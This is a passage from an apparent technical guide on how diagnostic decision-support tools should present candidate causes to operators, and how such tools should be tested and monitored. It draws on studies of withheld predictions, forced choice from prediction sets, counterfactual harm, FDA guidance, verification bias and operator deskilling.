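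The classifier's own confidence was a better guide on both datasets, with figures of 98.3% and 96.9%. The pulse rate may still be worth checking, because it also helped to separate right from wrong diagnoses when the classifier was confident. But it isn't a fully independent check, because the same network produces both the diagnosis and the estimated rate, and one bad recording could spoil both. Measuring the vibrations again with a different sensor gives better evidence.

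Language models can also suggest checks. Vyas and Mercangöz asked their models to list the evidence for and against each fault and the checks that would tell the faults apart. They report how well the models ranked the faults but not whether the suggested checks were any good.

If no check can separate two causes, the operator may have to try a repair and see whether it works. Suppose two pump faults are equally likely, and one takes an hour to repair while the other takes three. Starting with the shorter repair takes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2.5 hours, compared with four hours for doing both. But if the technician must open the pump before each attempt, and opening it takes more than three hours, doing both repairs while it is open is quicker on average.

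## How much should the tool decide, and how much the operator?

A list that names a worn bearing and a misaligned shaft leaves the technician to choose between them. The tool could instead name only the bearing, or give no answer when the scores are too close. Its designers must also decide whether the technician may consider causes that aren't on the list, and whether to show the list before or after the technician has formed an opinion. Researchers have tested all these options, mostly on tasks much simpler than repairing a pump.

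### One answer, two candidates or a full review

A semiconductor factory tests the chips on each silicon wafer and plots the failures on a map of the wafer. A ring of failures around the edge, or a long scratch, can be a clue to what went wrong in production. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (Chu and Chung, 2026) describes a system that sorts these maps into eight named patterns and a ninth category for no pattern. Depending on the map, the system gives the engineer one answer, two candidates or a request for a full review.

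To decide when two candidates make sense, the system needs to know which patterns look alike. A confusion matrix would show only which ones a particular classifier mixes up, so Chu and Chung built a table of look-alikes from the maps themselves:

1. They described each map with 23 numbers. Ten give the density of failed chips in rings from the centre outwards, six describe how failures are spread around the edge, and seven measure features such as how hollow or elongated the pattern is.
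2. For each named pattern, they fitted a probability distribution to the numbers from its training maps.
3. For each pair of patterns, they measured how well the second pattern's distribution explains the first pattern's maps, compared with the first pattern's own distribution. The smaller the difference, the more alike the two patterns are.
4. They gave each pattern a row in the table that adds up to 1. The pattern itself gets 0.8, and the other seven share the remaining 0.2 in proportion to their similarity.

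If the classifier's highest score is at least 0.95, the system shows the engineer one answer. Otherwise, it looks up the two highest-scoring patterns in the table and shows both if the pair's entry is at least 0.015. All other maps go to full review.

The second threshold is fairly lenient. If all seven alternatives were equally similar, each entry would be 0.2 ÷ 7, or about 0.029, so a pair fails only if its similarity is well below average. "No pattern" has an entry of zero with every named pattern, so the map goes to full review when the classifier can't tell whether there is a pattern at all.

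| | One answer | Two candidates | Full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wafers | 94.2% | 1.9% | 3.8% |
| First guess right | 99.75% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Right answer among first two | – | 95.2% | 96.1% |

The tool gave a single answer less often for wafers with a named pattern than the overall 94.2% suggests, because about 85% of the test wafers had no pattern. The published counts imply that 97% of the wafers without a pattern got a single answer, compared with 77% of those with a named pattern. But even if every error fell on a wafer with a named pattern, about 98% of the single answers for such wafers would still be right.

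For wafers with two candidates, adding the second raised the chance of including the right answer by 18 percentage points. The top two guesses contained the right answer slightly more often for wafers sent to full review than for two-candidate wafers, because most of the full-review wafers had no pattern and "no pattern" was always one of the top two guesses for them. Among wafers with a named pattern, the top two guesses included it in 98.2% of the two-candidate cases and 90.9% of the full reviews.

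Chu and Chung argue that a pair such as "edge cluster or no pattern" has little use because it doesn't give the engineer two defects to compare. That is debatable, since an engineer may be able to tell at a glance whether a cluster is there. They also tested a simpler rule that shows two candidates whenever the two highest scores add up to at least 0.95. It showed pairs for 4.8% of wafers, and 98.1% of those pairs included the right answer. Only 1.2% of wafers needed a full review, but about three-quarters of the pairs included "no pattern".

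Chu and Chung assign a cost of 1 to a full review, 0.2 to checking a pair of candidate answers, and 10 to a wrong single answer. At these costs, their system averages 0.0656 per wafer, 19% less than sending every doubtful wafer to full review. Their estimate includes no penalty for a pair that omits the right answer. If that error also cost 10, the saving would shrink to about 8%.

At the original prices, the simpler rule would cost about 0.044 per wafer, a third less than the system with the table. It would remain cheaper unless checking a pair that includes "no pattern" took at least about four-fifths as much effort as a full review. The table's value therefore depends on how engineers handle such pairs, but no engineers took part in the study.

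A maintenance team could copy the three-way design but would need to set thresholds that suit its own classifier. The pump classifier's highest score averages about 0.60, so few breakdowns would reach a threshold of 0.95. Chu and Chung leave new and mixed patterns to future work, so a new pattern could still get a single confident answer.

### When the tool withholds a prediction

Withholding doubtful predictions seems safe, because the operator can then decide as if the tool didn't exist. *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician assessed nine patients who were struggling to breathe and who could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none.

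The clinicians had no AI help with the first three patients. For the other six, a model gave a score for each disease. The researchers had picked out 28 of the model's predictions, nearly all of them wrong. One group saw these predictions, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you" instead. Both groups saw the remaining predictions, which were mostly right.

The table shows how clinicians did on the diseases covered by those 28 predictions. A false positive is a disease the clinician diagnosed but the patient didn't have, and a false negative is one the clinician missed.

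| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| False positive rate | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| False negative rate | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the predictions brought clinicians' accuracy almost back to its level without AI, but they made fewer false positive diagnoses and missed more diseases than they did without AI. The rise in missed diagnoses, from 39% to 46%, could have been chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

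Withholding a wrong prediction was still better than showing it, because withholding it halved the false positive rate and left the false negative rate about the same.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent. Before starting, these clinicians had to answer a question correctly to show they understood that a missing score didn't mean this, so a better explanation may not be enough. Alternatively, the diseases with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. A pump technician could make the same mistake if the tool scored the bearing and the shaft but not the seal. A prompt such as "seal not assessed, inspect it" might help, though the study didn't test one.

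In the comparison with no AI, the patients without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the difference. The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold. A real tool would have to rely on its own uncertainty estimates, so it would withhold more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

### Should the operator have to choose from the list?

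Most tools let the operator reject every candidate. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether this freedom helps. They asked 2,751 people to identify the objects in 1,200 distorted photographs, with 16 possible answers. People were right 76.0% of the time on their own, compared with 84.8% for the classifier.

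Conformal prediction was used to turn the classifier's scores into lists of varying length. Some participants had to choose from the list, while others could select "Other" and pick an answer that wasn't listed. Those who had to choose from the list were more accurate at every coverage setting that gave competitive results.

This appears to be because people weren't good at recognising incomplete lists. When they had the "Other" option, they found the right answer outside an incomplete list less often than they chose a wrong answer when the list contained the right one. This comparison is a little unfair to free choice, because some of those wrong answers were on the list, and forcing people to choose from it wouldn't prevent them. The difference in overall accuracy is stronger evidence.

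Coverage largely determines which design is better. Let q be the coverage and r the share of incomplete lists for which the operator finds the true cause anyway. Let s be the share of complete lists for which the operator goes outside the list and loses an answer they would otherwise have got right. Free choice gives higher accuracy when:

(1 − q) × r > q × s

Suppose operators find the true cause for 40% of incomplete lists. At 95% coverage, free choice is better only if they wrongly abandon fewer than about 2% of complete lists. At the pump classifier's 80% coverage, it is better as long as they wrongly abandon fewer than 10%.

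A technician with conclusive checks will eventually find nearly every unlisted fault and rarely abandon a correct candidate. In that case r is close to 1 and s is close to 0, so forcing a choice from the list would only do harm.

### Fighting fires with fewer options

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested forced choice on a series of decisions. 1,600 people played a game in which they tried to limit how many tiles caught fire in a wildfire on a 100-tile grid. At each step, the player put out one burning tile, and the fire could then spread to its neighbours.

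An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the player could choose only tiles that scored close enough to the best one. With the best setting for "close enough", players did 29.65% better than people who could choose any burning tile and 2.31% better than the AI agent playing alone.

Those two figures imply that the agent alone did about 28% better than unaided people, so most of the gain didn't require any human choice. The researchers picked the best of many settings, which tends to exaggerate a small advantage like 2.31%. But several settings appeared to beat the agent, so the advantage probably wasn't just luck.

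The experiment doesn't show that restricting players was better than advising them, because it didn't include a group who saw the agent's preferred tiles but could choose others. The game also suited restriction unusually well, because every possible action was on the screen and the agent had learned to play under the same rules.

### Harm behind a better average

Forced choice can raise average accuracy while leading some people to make errors they would otherwise have avoided. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this counterfactual harm. It occurs when a person answers correctly alone but would have answered incorrectly with the system. The average counterfactual harm is the share of all cases in which this happens.

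Suppose technicians have to name a pump's fault before opening it, and the classifier's list contains the true fault in 80 of 100 breakdowns. Working alone, they are right in 50 of those 80 and 10 of the other 20. When they have to choose from the list, they are right in 68 of the 80 and none of the 20. Accuracy rises from 60% to 68%, but technicians now get at least ten breakdowns wrong that they would have got right alone.

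The exact number depends on how the list affects technicians when it contains the true fault. Even then, it might confuse a few who would otherwise have been right. Researchers can't observe this directly in any experiment, because the same person can't diagnose the same case for the first time both with and without the list.

The researchers therefore consider two assumptions. The stronger one, counterfactual monotonicity, is that if a person picks the true cause from a long list, they would also pick it from any shorter list that still includes it. Working without help is the same as choosing from a list of every possible cause. Under this assumption, a list that contains the true cause never harms anyone, so the harm in the pump example is exactly ten breakdowns. A team could calculate this harm from technicians' unaided answers and the classifier's lists, without deploying the tool.

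This assumption also makes it quicker to find the best list length, because researchers can infer from a person's answer to one list how that person would have answered some longer or shorter ones. The 2,751-person experiment had at most 120 different thresholds to compare. A method that uses the assumption needs only about seven answers to learn something about all of them, instead of one answer for each.

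The weaker assumption, interventional monotonicity, requires only that people are, on average, at least as likely to pick the true cause from a shorter list that contains it as from a longer one. Experiments can test this, and Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez found that it held for all but the easiest photographs, on which people were nearly always right anyway.

Under the weaker assumption, complete lists may harm some people, but they must help at least as many. Only people who were wrong on their own can be helped, so their number caps the harm from complete lists. In the pump example, technicians working alone were wrong in 30 of the 80 breakdowns with complete lists, so the total harm lies between 10 and 40 breakdowns. That range is too wide to be very useful, and Straitouri and colleagues also found large gaps in their tests.

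A team that accepts the stronger assumption can set a limit on harm. It takes a set of past cases with unaided answers and counts those in which the operator was right but the true cause was missing from the list. It then uses the shortest lists for which:

(harmed cases + 1) ÷ (all cases + 1) ≤ limit

With 99 past cases, the lists may harm at most four of them if the limit is 5%, and none if it is 1%. The guarantee has the same limitations as that of conformal prediction.

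Longer lists do less harm, but they leave more wrong answers for people to choose. On the distorted photographs, the list settings with the highest accuracy exceeded a harm limit of 1%. The researchers found a similar trade-off with five classifiers. They mostly used a statistical model to estimate how people would choose, but people's choices in the 2,751-person experiment showed the same pattern.

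This measure counts every wrong answer as equally harmful, so a hospital might want a separate, stricter limit for dangerous diseases such as melanoma.

### Where forced choice works and where it fails

Forced choice suits closed tasks, such as sorting photographs into 16 known categories, where every possible answer is already a category and the operator can't gather more evidence. The operator only has to judge between the candidates, and people often do that worse when there are more of them. Forced choice also works better when new cases resemble old ones and someone can correct mistakes later.

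Diagnosis usually fails at least one of these conditions. If the pump has a thirteenth fault, a technician who must choose from the list will give a wrong diagnosis, even if they can see the problem. A change in circumstances could be worse. The lists from the kidney disease models described earlier included the correct diagnosis for at most 25% of patients from a new hospital database. A physician who had to choose from those lists could have been right for at most a quarter of these patients, not counting any with an empty list, for whom the rules of the photograph experiment would have allowed a free choice.

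A forced choice can also hide the tool's failures. If technicians can't record an unlisted fault, the repair log will contain only the twelve known faults, and a classifier trained on that log won't learn to recognize any others.

As a compromise, the tool could restrict the order of the pump checks without restricting the diagnosis. It could require the technician to rule out a likely cause that is quick to check, such as the blocked inlet, before opening the pump, then let the technician name any fault, including one the classifier has no label for. This would keep some of the discipline of forced choice and add at most a few short checks. The tool would still need an override for emergencies.

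### Before or after the operator's own judgement

Operators who see the list first may never form their own opinion, but if they form one first, they may pay little attention to the list. *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2015) compared the two orders by asking 297 general practitioners to diagnose nine simulated patients. One group saw a list of possible diagnoses before asking for further information. A second group gave a diagnosis first, then saw which other diagnoses they couldn't yet rule out. A third group received no suggestions.

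Early suggestions raised accuracy by about six percentage points compared with no suggestions, while late ones had no clear effect. The margins of error overlap, so this is only weak evidence that early suggestions are better than late ones. The researchers detected no difference in how the groups searched for information, so early suggestions may have helped mainly by changing how the doctors interpreted what they found.

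Studies described earlier suggest that each order has a drawback. The internists who listed their own diagnoses before consulting AMIE tended to stick to them, while the physicians in the skin study by Xu and colleagues depended more on the model when they saw its answer first. The clinicians in the study of withheld predictions also saw the model's scores before diagnosing, which may be one reason the wrong scores did so much damage.

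Whether the operator should see the tool's list before or after forming an opinion probably depends on what the operator still has to do. The general practitioners who got early suggestions could use the list while they gathered evidence. The internists had already read the whole case, so the list could only prompt them to reconsider. The list should be most useful if it arrives before the operator chooses tests, and an independent first opinion matters most when the operator knows something the tool doesn't.

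Before seeing the list, the pump technician could spend half a minute noting a first impression and anything the sensors can't record, such as a recent repair or a burning smell. The list would then appear before the technician opens the pump. If the note and the list disagree, the technician can look for a check that distinguishes between the two explanations. The experiments described here didn't test this order, so a team should try it on a few dozen breakdowns before making it a rule.

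In an emergency, even a short delay may be too long. A tool that detects a dangerous fault should show it immediately, whether or not the operator has written anything down.

### Lists and single answers under US guidance

In US medicine, whether a tool gives one answer or a list can affect whether it counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it applies the law in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, its final guidance from January 2026.

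Software must meet four criteria to qualify for the exclusion. According to Mondaq's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh*, the first is that it doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain kinds of signals. A tool that diagnoses skin diseases from medical images therefore can't qualify, however many candidates it lists. The second criterion concerns the medical information the software uses.

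The third criterion, which bears most directly on lists, requires that the software's purpose be to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, software fails this criterion under both the 2022 and 2026 versions if it provides a specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive. The 2022 version also contrasted a single selected output with a list of options, but the 2026 version drops that wording. CITI Program includes lists and prioritised lists of diagnostic options among its examples of what typically meets the third criterion, provided the software also meets the others.

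The FDA now "intends to exercise enforcement discretion" for software that gives a single answer, if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software meets all the other requirements. This means the FDA doesn't plan to enforce the device rules for that software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA hasn't changed its interpretation of the law and doesn't explain how developers should decide that only one option is clinically appropriate. A developer who replaces a list with its top entry therefore can't assume that the new policy applies.

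The fourth criterion, quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), requires software to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations. The software must not be intended to make the professional rely primarily on those recommendations. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) reports that the FDA now considers time-critical decisions under this criterion, because professionals who lack time to consider other information are more prone to automation bias. Presenting a list of causes therefore doesn't by itself settle a tool's legal status.

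## How should the tool be tested before use and watched afterwards?

In a test on 100 old breakdowns, the maintenance team's classifier included the fault named in the repair record in its list of three 80 times. This doesn't show whether the list helps technicians, because none of them used it in the test. The 80% figure also averages over common and rare faults and depends on repair records that may be wrong.

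### What to measure

| Measurement | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Coverage for each cause | Of the breakdowns with a given true fault, the share in which the list included it |
| Accuracy by type of list | The share of correct final diagnoses, counted separately for lists with and without the true fault |
| Time to a confirmed cause | The time from the start of the search until a conclusive check or a test run confirms the fault |
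| Looking beyond the list | Of the breakdowns in which the list omits the true fault, the share in which the technician checks an unlisted fault |

To learn how an incomplete list affects accuracy, the team also has to run the classifier in the background when technicians work without it. Cases that a classifier misses are often harder for everyone, as they were in the Japanese trial described earlier, so the fair comparison is between technicians who saw an incomplete list and those who worked without the classifier but would have seen an incomplete list if they had used it.

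Average times for solved cases can hide part of a list's benefit, so the team could instead report the share of all breakdowns solved within four hours. It should also count how often technicians abandon a list that contains the true fault, because measuring only how often they look beyond a list would give a perfect score to someone who ignored every list.

Testers should count unresolved cases separately, because leaving a case open can be better than closing it with a wrong diagnosis. *JustDiag!* (Bi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that tracks the evidence for and against each possible cause of a software failure. The system closed 62 of 66 real incidents, while a version without this tracking closed 65. But the system with tracking scored higher on its final answers, at 57.7 against 51.0.

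### Missing from the pool or ranked too low

Diagnostic tools for large systems often pick a pool of candidates from hundreds of sensors, then rank the pool. In September 2026, Muhammad, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Where Root Cause Analysis Fails*, audited four public benchmarks to find out which step causes the errors. They split the usual score in two:

top-k accuracy = share of cases with the true cause in the pool × share of those cases in which it ranks among the first k

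The table shows their results when a language model ranked the candidates in pools of up to 15. The last three rows are for test applications from one benchmark, and each application is made up of many small software services.

| System | Faults | Cause not in pool | In pool but not first | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water distribution | 14 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Water treatment | 36 | 33% | 45% | 21% |
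| Building ventilation and heating | 48 | 38% | 47% | 15% |
| Online Boutique | 125 | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Sock Shop | 125 | 0% | 13% | 87% |
| Train Ticket | 125 | 9% | 26% | 65% |

A common way to build the pool of candidates is to take the sensors whose readings rose most. Pools built this way included the true cause for 98% to 100% of the software faults, because the researchers who planted those faults had chosen ones that raise the faulty service's own readings. For the industrial faults, the figure was only 35% to 64%. In 43 of the 53 industrial misses, the reading at the true cause switched state, fell or didn't change. For example, a valve that sticks open may show a constant position while a tank downstream overflows.

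Errors in building the pool of candidate causes and errors in ranking it need separate fixes. If the true cause is missing, the pool has to be improved. In the water treatment plant, Muhammad and colleagues did this by also looking for the sensors that changed earliest and for switches that changed state, which raised the share of true causes in the pool from 53% to 67%. If the true cause is in the pool but ranks tenth, the ranking needs better evidence about each candidate or more knowledge of how the plant works.

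Top-k accuracy can therefore hide an improvement. When the language model also received a short document describing the water treatment plant, its first-guess accuracy fell from 21.3% to 14.8%, so the document seemed harmful. Muhammad and colleagues then reserved a place in the pool for the true cause. For the 11 faults whose cause the pool had missed, the model ranked it first in 6 of 33 attempts with the document and in none without it. For the other faults, the count barely changed, from 24 of 72 attempts without the document to 22 with it. The document had helped with faults whose causes normally never reached the ranking step. But the 33 attempts were three runs on the same 11 faults, so the gain could come from as few as two of them.

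The pool's score needs checking too. In the building, many sensors had changed at the same moment, and the method kept them in the order of the columns in the data file. With that order, adding the earliest changes appeared to raise the share of causes in the pool from 35% to 65%. When the researchers instead broke the ties by size of change, the share was 31%.

The pump classifier scores twelve faults and lists the top three. It can miss the actual fault either because it ranked that fault below third or because the fault isn't one of the twelve. The team should record these two kinds of miss separately, because more training may fix the first but can't fix the second unless the team adds a category for the new fault.

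### How little a small test shows

NetCause, the cloud network tool, ranked a true cause among its first five in 17 of 31 incidents, or 55%. The 95% interval, which allows for chance in which incidents were tested, runs from roughly 38% to 71%. The same success rate would give an interval of 45% to 64% with 100 incidents and 50% to 60% with 400. Halving the interval's width takes about four times as many incidents.

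Small tests are also poor at showing which of two tools is better. Chraim and colleagues compared NetCause with a rule that combines the timing, distance and severity of each event. NetCause's top-ranked cause was right in 11 incidents and the rule's in six. When two tools are tested on the same incidents, only those where one is right and the other is wrong help show which is better. In the best case for NetCause, it was right in all six incidents that the rule got right, plus five more. Even then, if the tools were equally good, all five disagreements would favour the same tool one time in 16. When each tool listed five causes, the scores were 17 and 15, which is no evidence of a difference.

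The audit has the same weakness. Its largest gain over the best existing method on an industrial benchmark was 12 percentage points, for water distribution, which amounts to less than two of the 14 faults.

Class-conditional coverage, the coverage for each cause, is even harder to measure. Four of the nine cause categories in the NetCause test had only one incident each, so measured coverage for each of those four could only be 0% or 100%. To be 95% confident that coverage for one fault is at least 90%, a team needs 29 cases of that fault without a miss. For twelve pump faults, that means at least 348 breakdowns, and far more if some faults are rare. Until it has enough cases of a fault, the team should tell technicians that coverage for that fault is unknown.

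### How confirmed causes become biased labels

Collecting more cases won't help if the tool influences their labels. Suppose technicians use the list in another 100 breakdowns:

1. The list contains the true fault in 80 breakdowns. The technicians check the listed faults first and find all 80.
2. In the other 20, they find the true fault in eight. In another eight, they find some wear on a listed part, replace it and record it as the cause. They close the last four without recording a cause.
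3. The repair log now has 96 labelled breakdowns, and in 88 of them the recorded cause was on the list. Coverage appears to be 92%, although it is really 80%.
4. The team retrains the classifier on the log. Of the 20 faults it missed, only eight are there under the right name, so the next version has less chance to learn them and may leave them off its lists again.

A rising score may then mean only that the log's entries increasingly match the tool's answers. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) analyses a more extreme case, where developers repeatedly retrain a model on a mixture of human labels and the model's own answers. Retraining made image classifiers more accurate but also more biased. The pump log should degrade more slowly because a technician's check can contradict the classifier.

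Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, studied a milder form of the problem, in which the true label becomes known only if it was on the list. Their method adjusts the lists despite the missing labels, as long as new cases keep coming from the same source. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) drops that condition. But both methods rely on operators recognising the true cause whenever it is listed and never confirming a wrong one, so they don't cover the eight worn parts in step 2.

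### What medicine knows about unchecked cases

Medical researchers call a related problem verification bias. It arises when the result of a test affects who gets the definitive examination. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
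|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only a tenth of the people with normal scans had a biopsy. If people without a biopsy had cancer at the same rate as those with the same scan result who had one, there were about 50 cancers among the 400 normal scans and 67 among the 100 abnormal ones. The scan would then have detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

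The correction depends heavily on a few people's biopsy results. If two of the 40 biopsied people with normal scans had cancer, the corrected figure would be 77%, compared with 87% if only one did. In a simulation by Cronin and Vickers, a screening study of 5,000 people that verified 10% of them was only as precise as a fully verified study of about 100.

The correction also assumes that nothing except the scan affected who had a biopsy. But doctors also act on symptoms and other clues, and a model can learn a false pattern from their choices. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models to predict from heart tracings which patients went on to have a blocked artery opened or bypassed. The training data came from patients whose doctors had sent them for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries.

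Among examined patients, the models gave a higher score to the patient who needed such treatment than to the one who didn't in 74% to 77% of pairs. Among patients whose doctors hadn't ordered heart tests, they gave a higher score to the patient who had a serious heart problem within 30 days in only 38% to 48% of pairs, which is worse than guessing.

Schubert and colleagues attribute the reversal to how doctors choose whom to examine. A patient with a normal tracing gets the examination only if something else is worrying, such as severe symptoms. Normal tracings can therefore look dangerous among examined patients even though they are reassuring in everyone else. Some of the drop may come from the change in the outcome measured, since a heart problem within 30 days is an imperfect sign of a missed blockage. But models trained on types of heart attack that show clearly on a tracing still did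 better than chance in the unexamined patients, at 68% to 71%, which supports the first explanation.

### Investigating a random sample

The most reliable remedy is to investigate some cases fully regardless of the tool's answer. ATHENA, a study of more than 47,000 women described in *Approaches to triage optimization in HPV primary screening*, sent women for a close examination of the cervix if either of two screening tests was abnormal, along with a random subset of women whose tests were both normal. Such checks can find disease that the tests missed. According to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*, a prevention trial that took biopsies at its end found cancer in about 15% of men with a normal physical examination and a blood test below the usual threshold.

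For the pump, the team could select one breakdown in ten at random before anyone sees a list. The team stores the classifier's list out of sight while the technician checks all twelve faults and then runs the pump to confirm the repair. Someone who hasn't seen the list decides the true cause. With 400 breakdowns a year, this gives 40 full investigations. If the hidden list contains the true fault in 32 of them, estimated coverage is 80%, with an interval of about 65% to 90%. The interval is wide, but it would still show that the 92% from the repair log is too high.

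The investigation has to be good enough to find the cause. *Beyond overall accuracy*, a review of AI screening for tuberculosis, cites a study of patients' household members in which routine testing of one sputum sample detected only 7 of 23 cases. Every cause should also meet the same standard of proof. If the technician opens the pump to confirm a listed fault but accepts an unlisted one because the pump restarted, the comparison is unfair. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better examination after positive results than after negative ones makes a test look more accurate than it is.

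The classifier must also stay the same during the audit. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) stresses that an audit's guarantees hold only if the developers finalize the method for choosing candidates before seeing the audit's labels. A team that uses the 40 investigations to improve the classifier needs new investigations to test the revised version.

The random sample can also supply clean labels for retraining. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) proposes this for medical risk scores, because treatment guided by a score changes the outcomes from which the next version learns. However, patients in the sample lose any benefit of the score. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) sets the sample size by weighing their loss against the harm that an inaccurate score would do to everyone else. A plant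 could exempt emergencies from the sample, but the measured coverage would then not apply to them.

### Building the trial

A trial randomly assigns operators or cases to have the list or go without it. Operators working without the list should keep whatever they normally use. In the study of internists and AMIE, ordinary searching alone gave about 60% of the improvement over no help that internists achieved with AMIE. The pump technicians in the comparison group should therefore have their manuals, their colleagues and a fixed list of the three most common faults.

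Lists in the test should omit the true cause as often as they do in normal use. In the trial with Berlin students, half of the lists omitted the true cause, and lists raised accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. If only 20% had omitted it, the same effects would have given a gain of nearly 20 points. However, a realistic mix contains few incomplete lists. If 80% of lists include the true cause, the team needs 500 breakdowns with the list to observe 100 incomplete ones.

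If a trial randomises each case separately, seeing the list in one case may change how a technician works on later cases without it. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of such tools dealt with changes in users' behaviour. If technicians gradually come to trust the list too much, a trial that shows it in half of the cases will underestimate how much they would come to trust it in full use.

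Wang and Baiocchi split a tool's overall effect into its effect on a first-time user and the change that comes with repeated use. If a list raises accuracy by ten points at first and repeated use then lowers it by four, the overall gain is six and may still be falling. They define the effect on skill as the difference between people who have just lost the tool and people who never had it.

To measure all of these, they propose that some people always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. With five time periods, this design needs at least ten people. It estimates the overall effect less precisely than a trial in which each person either always or never has the tool, so the simpler trial is probably better for a plant with few technicians.

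An even simpler test is to turn the tool on and off on alternate days. *Artificial intelligence for pediatric fracture detection* describes a hospital that switched its AI on and off on a daily schedule. Radiology staff or other reviewers revised the diagnosis the next day in 5.7% of 262 examinations with the AI and 8.6% of 405 without it. The difference could easily be due to chance. If those were the true rates, a trial would need roughly 1,200 examinations in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The same physicians also worked with and without the AI, so any lasting effect on their habits would have affected both groups.

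The people who judge the diagnoses shouldn't know who had the list. There should be more than one judge, because judges can disagree, as the two engineers in the Volvo study did. In the trial of Spanish family physicians, Cusacovich and colleagues used three independent judges and took the majority verdict. The judges' agreement was 0.90 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

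### Do operators lose skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible growths on the video as the doctor examines the bowel. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues in Poland. After AI became routine, doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before.

The fall may not reflect a loss of skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises the published objections. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, only 19 doctors took part, and neither the number of growths found per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

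*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
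| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group was clearly better or worse after using AI than before. But the study can't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Three of the seven less experienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

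*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) reports a randomised experiment on a much simpler task, in which 585 people solved fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant. After the assistant was removed, those who had used it solved fewer problems than those who had worked alone. This happened within a single session, so it may reflect lower effort more than lost skill.

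These studies didn't test candidate lists. A pump technician with a list still inspects the parts, so that skill gets regular practice. Thinking of faults nobody has suggested may get less practice, and the technician needs that skill most when the list is incomplete. To help the team watch for a decline, technicians could write down their first three suspects before starting the checks whenever they investigate a breakdown without the list. The team would need the same record from several months before launch, because otherwise poor guesses could mean that the technicians had never been good at guessing.
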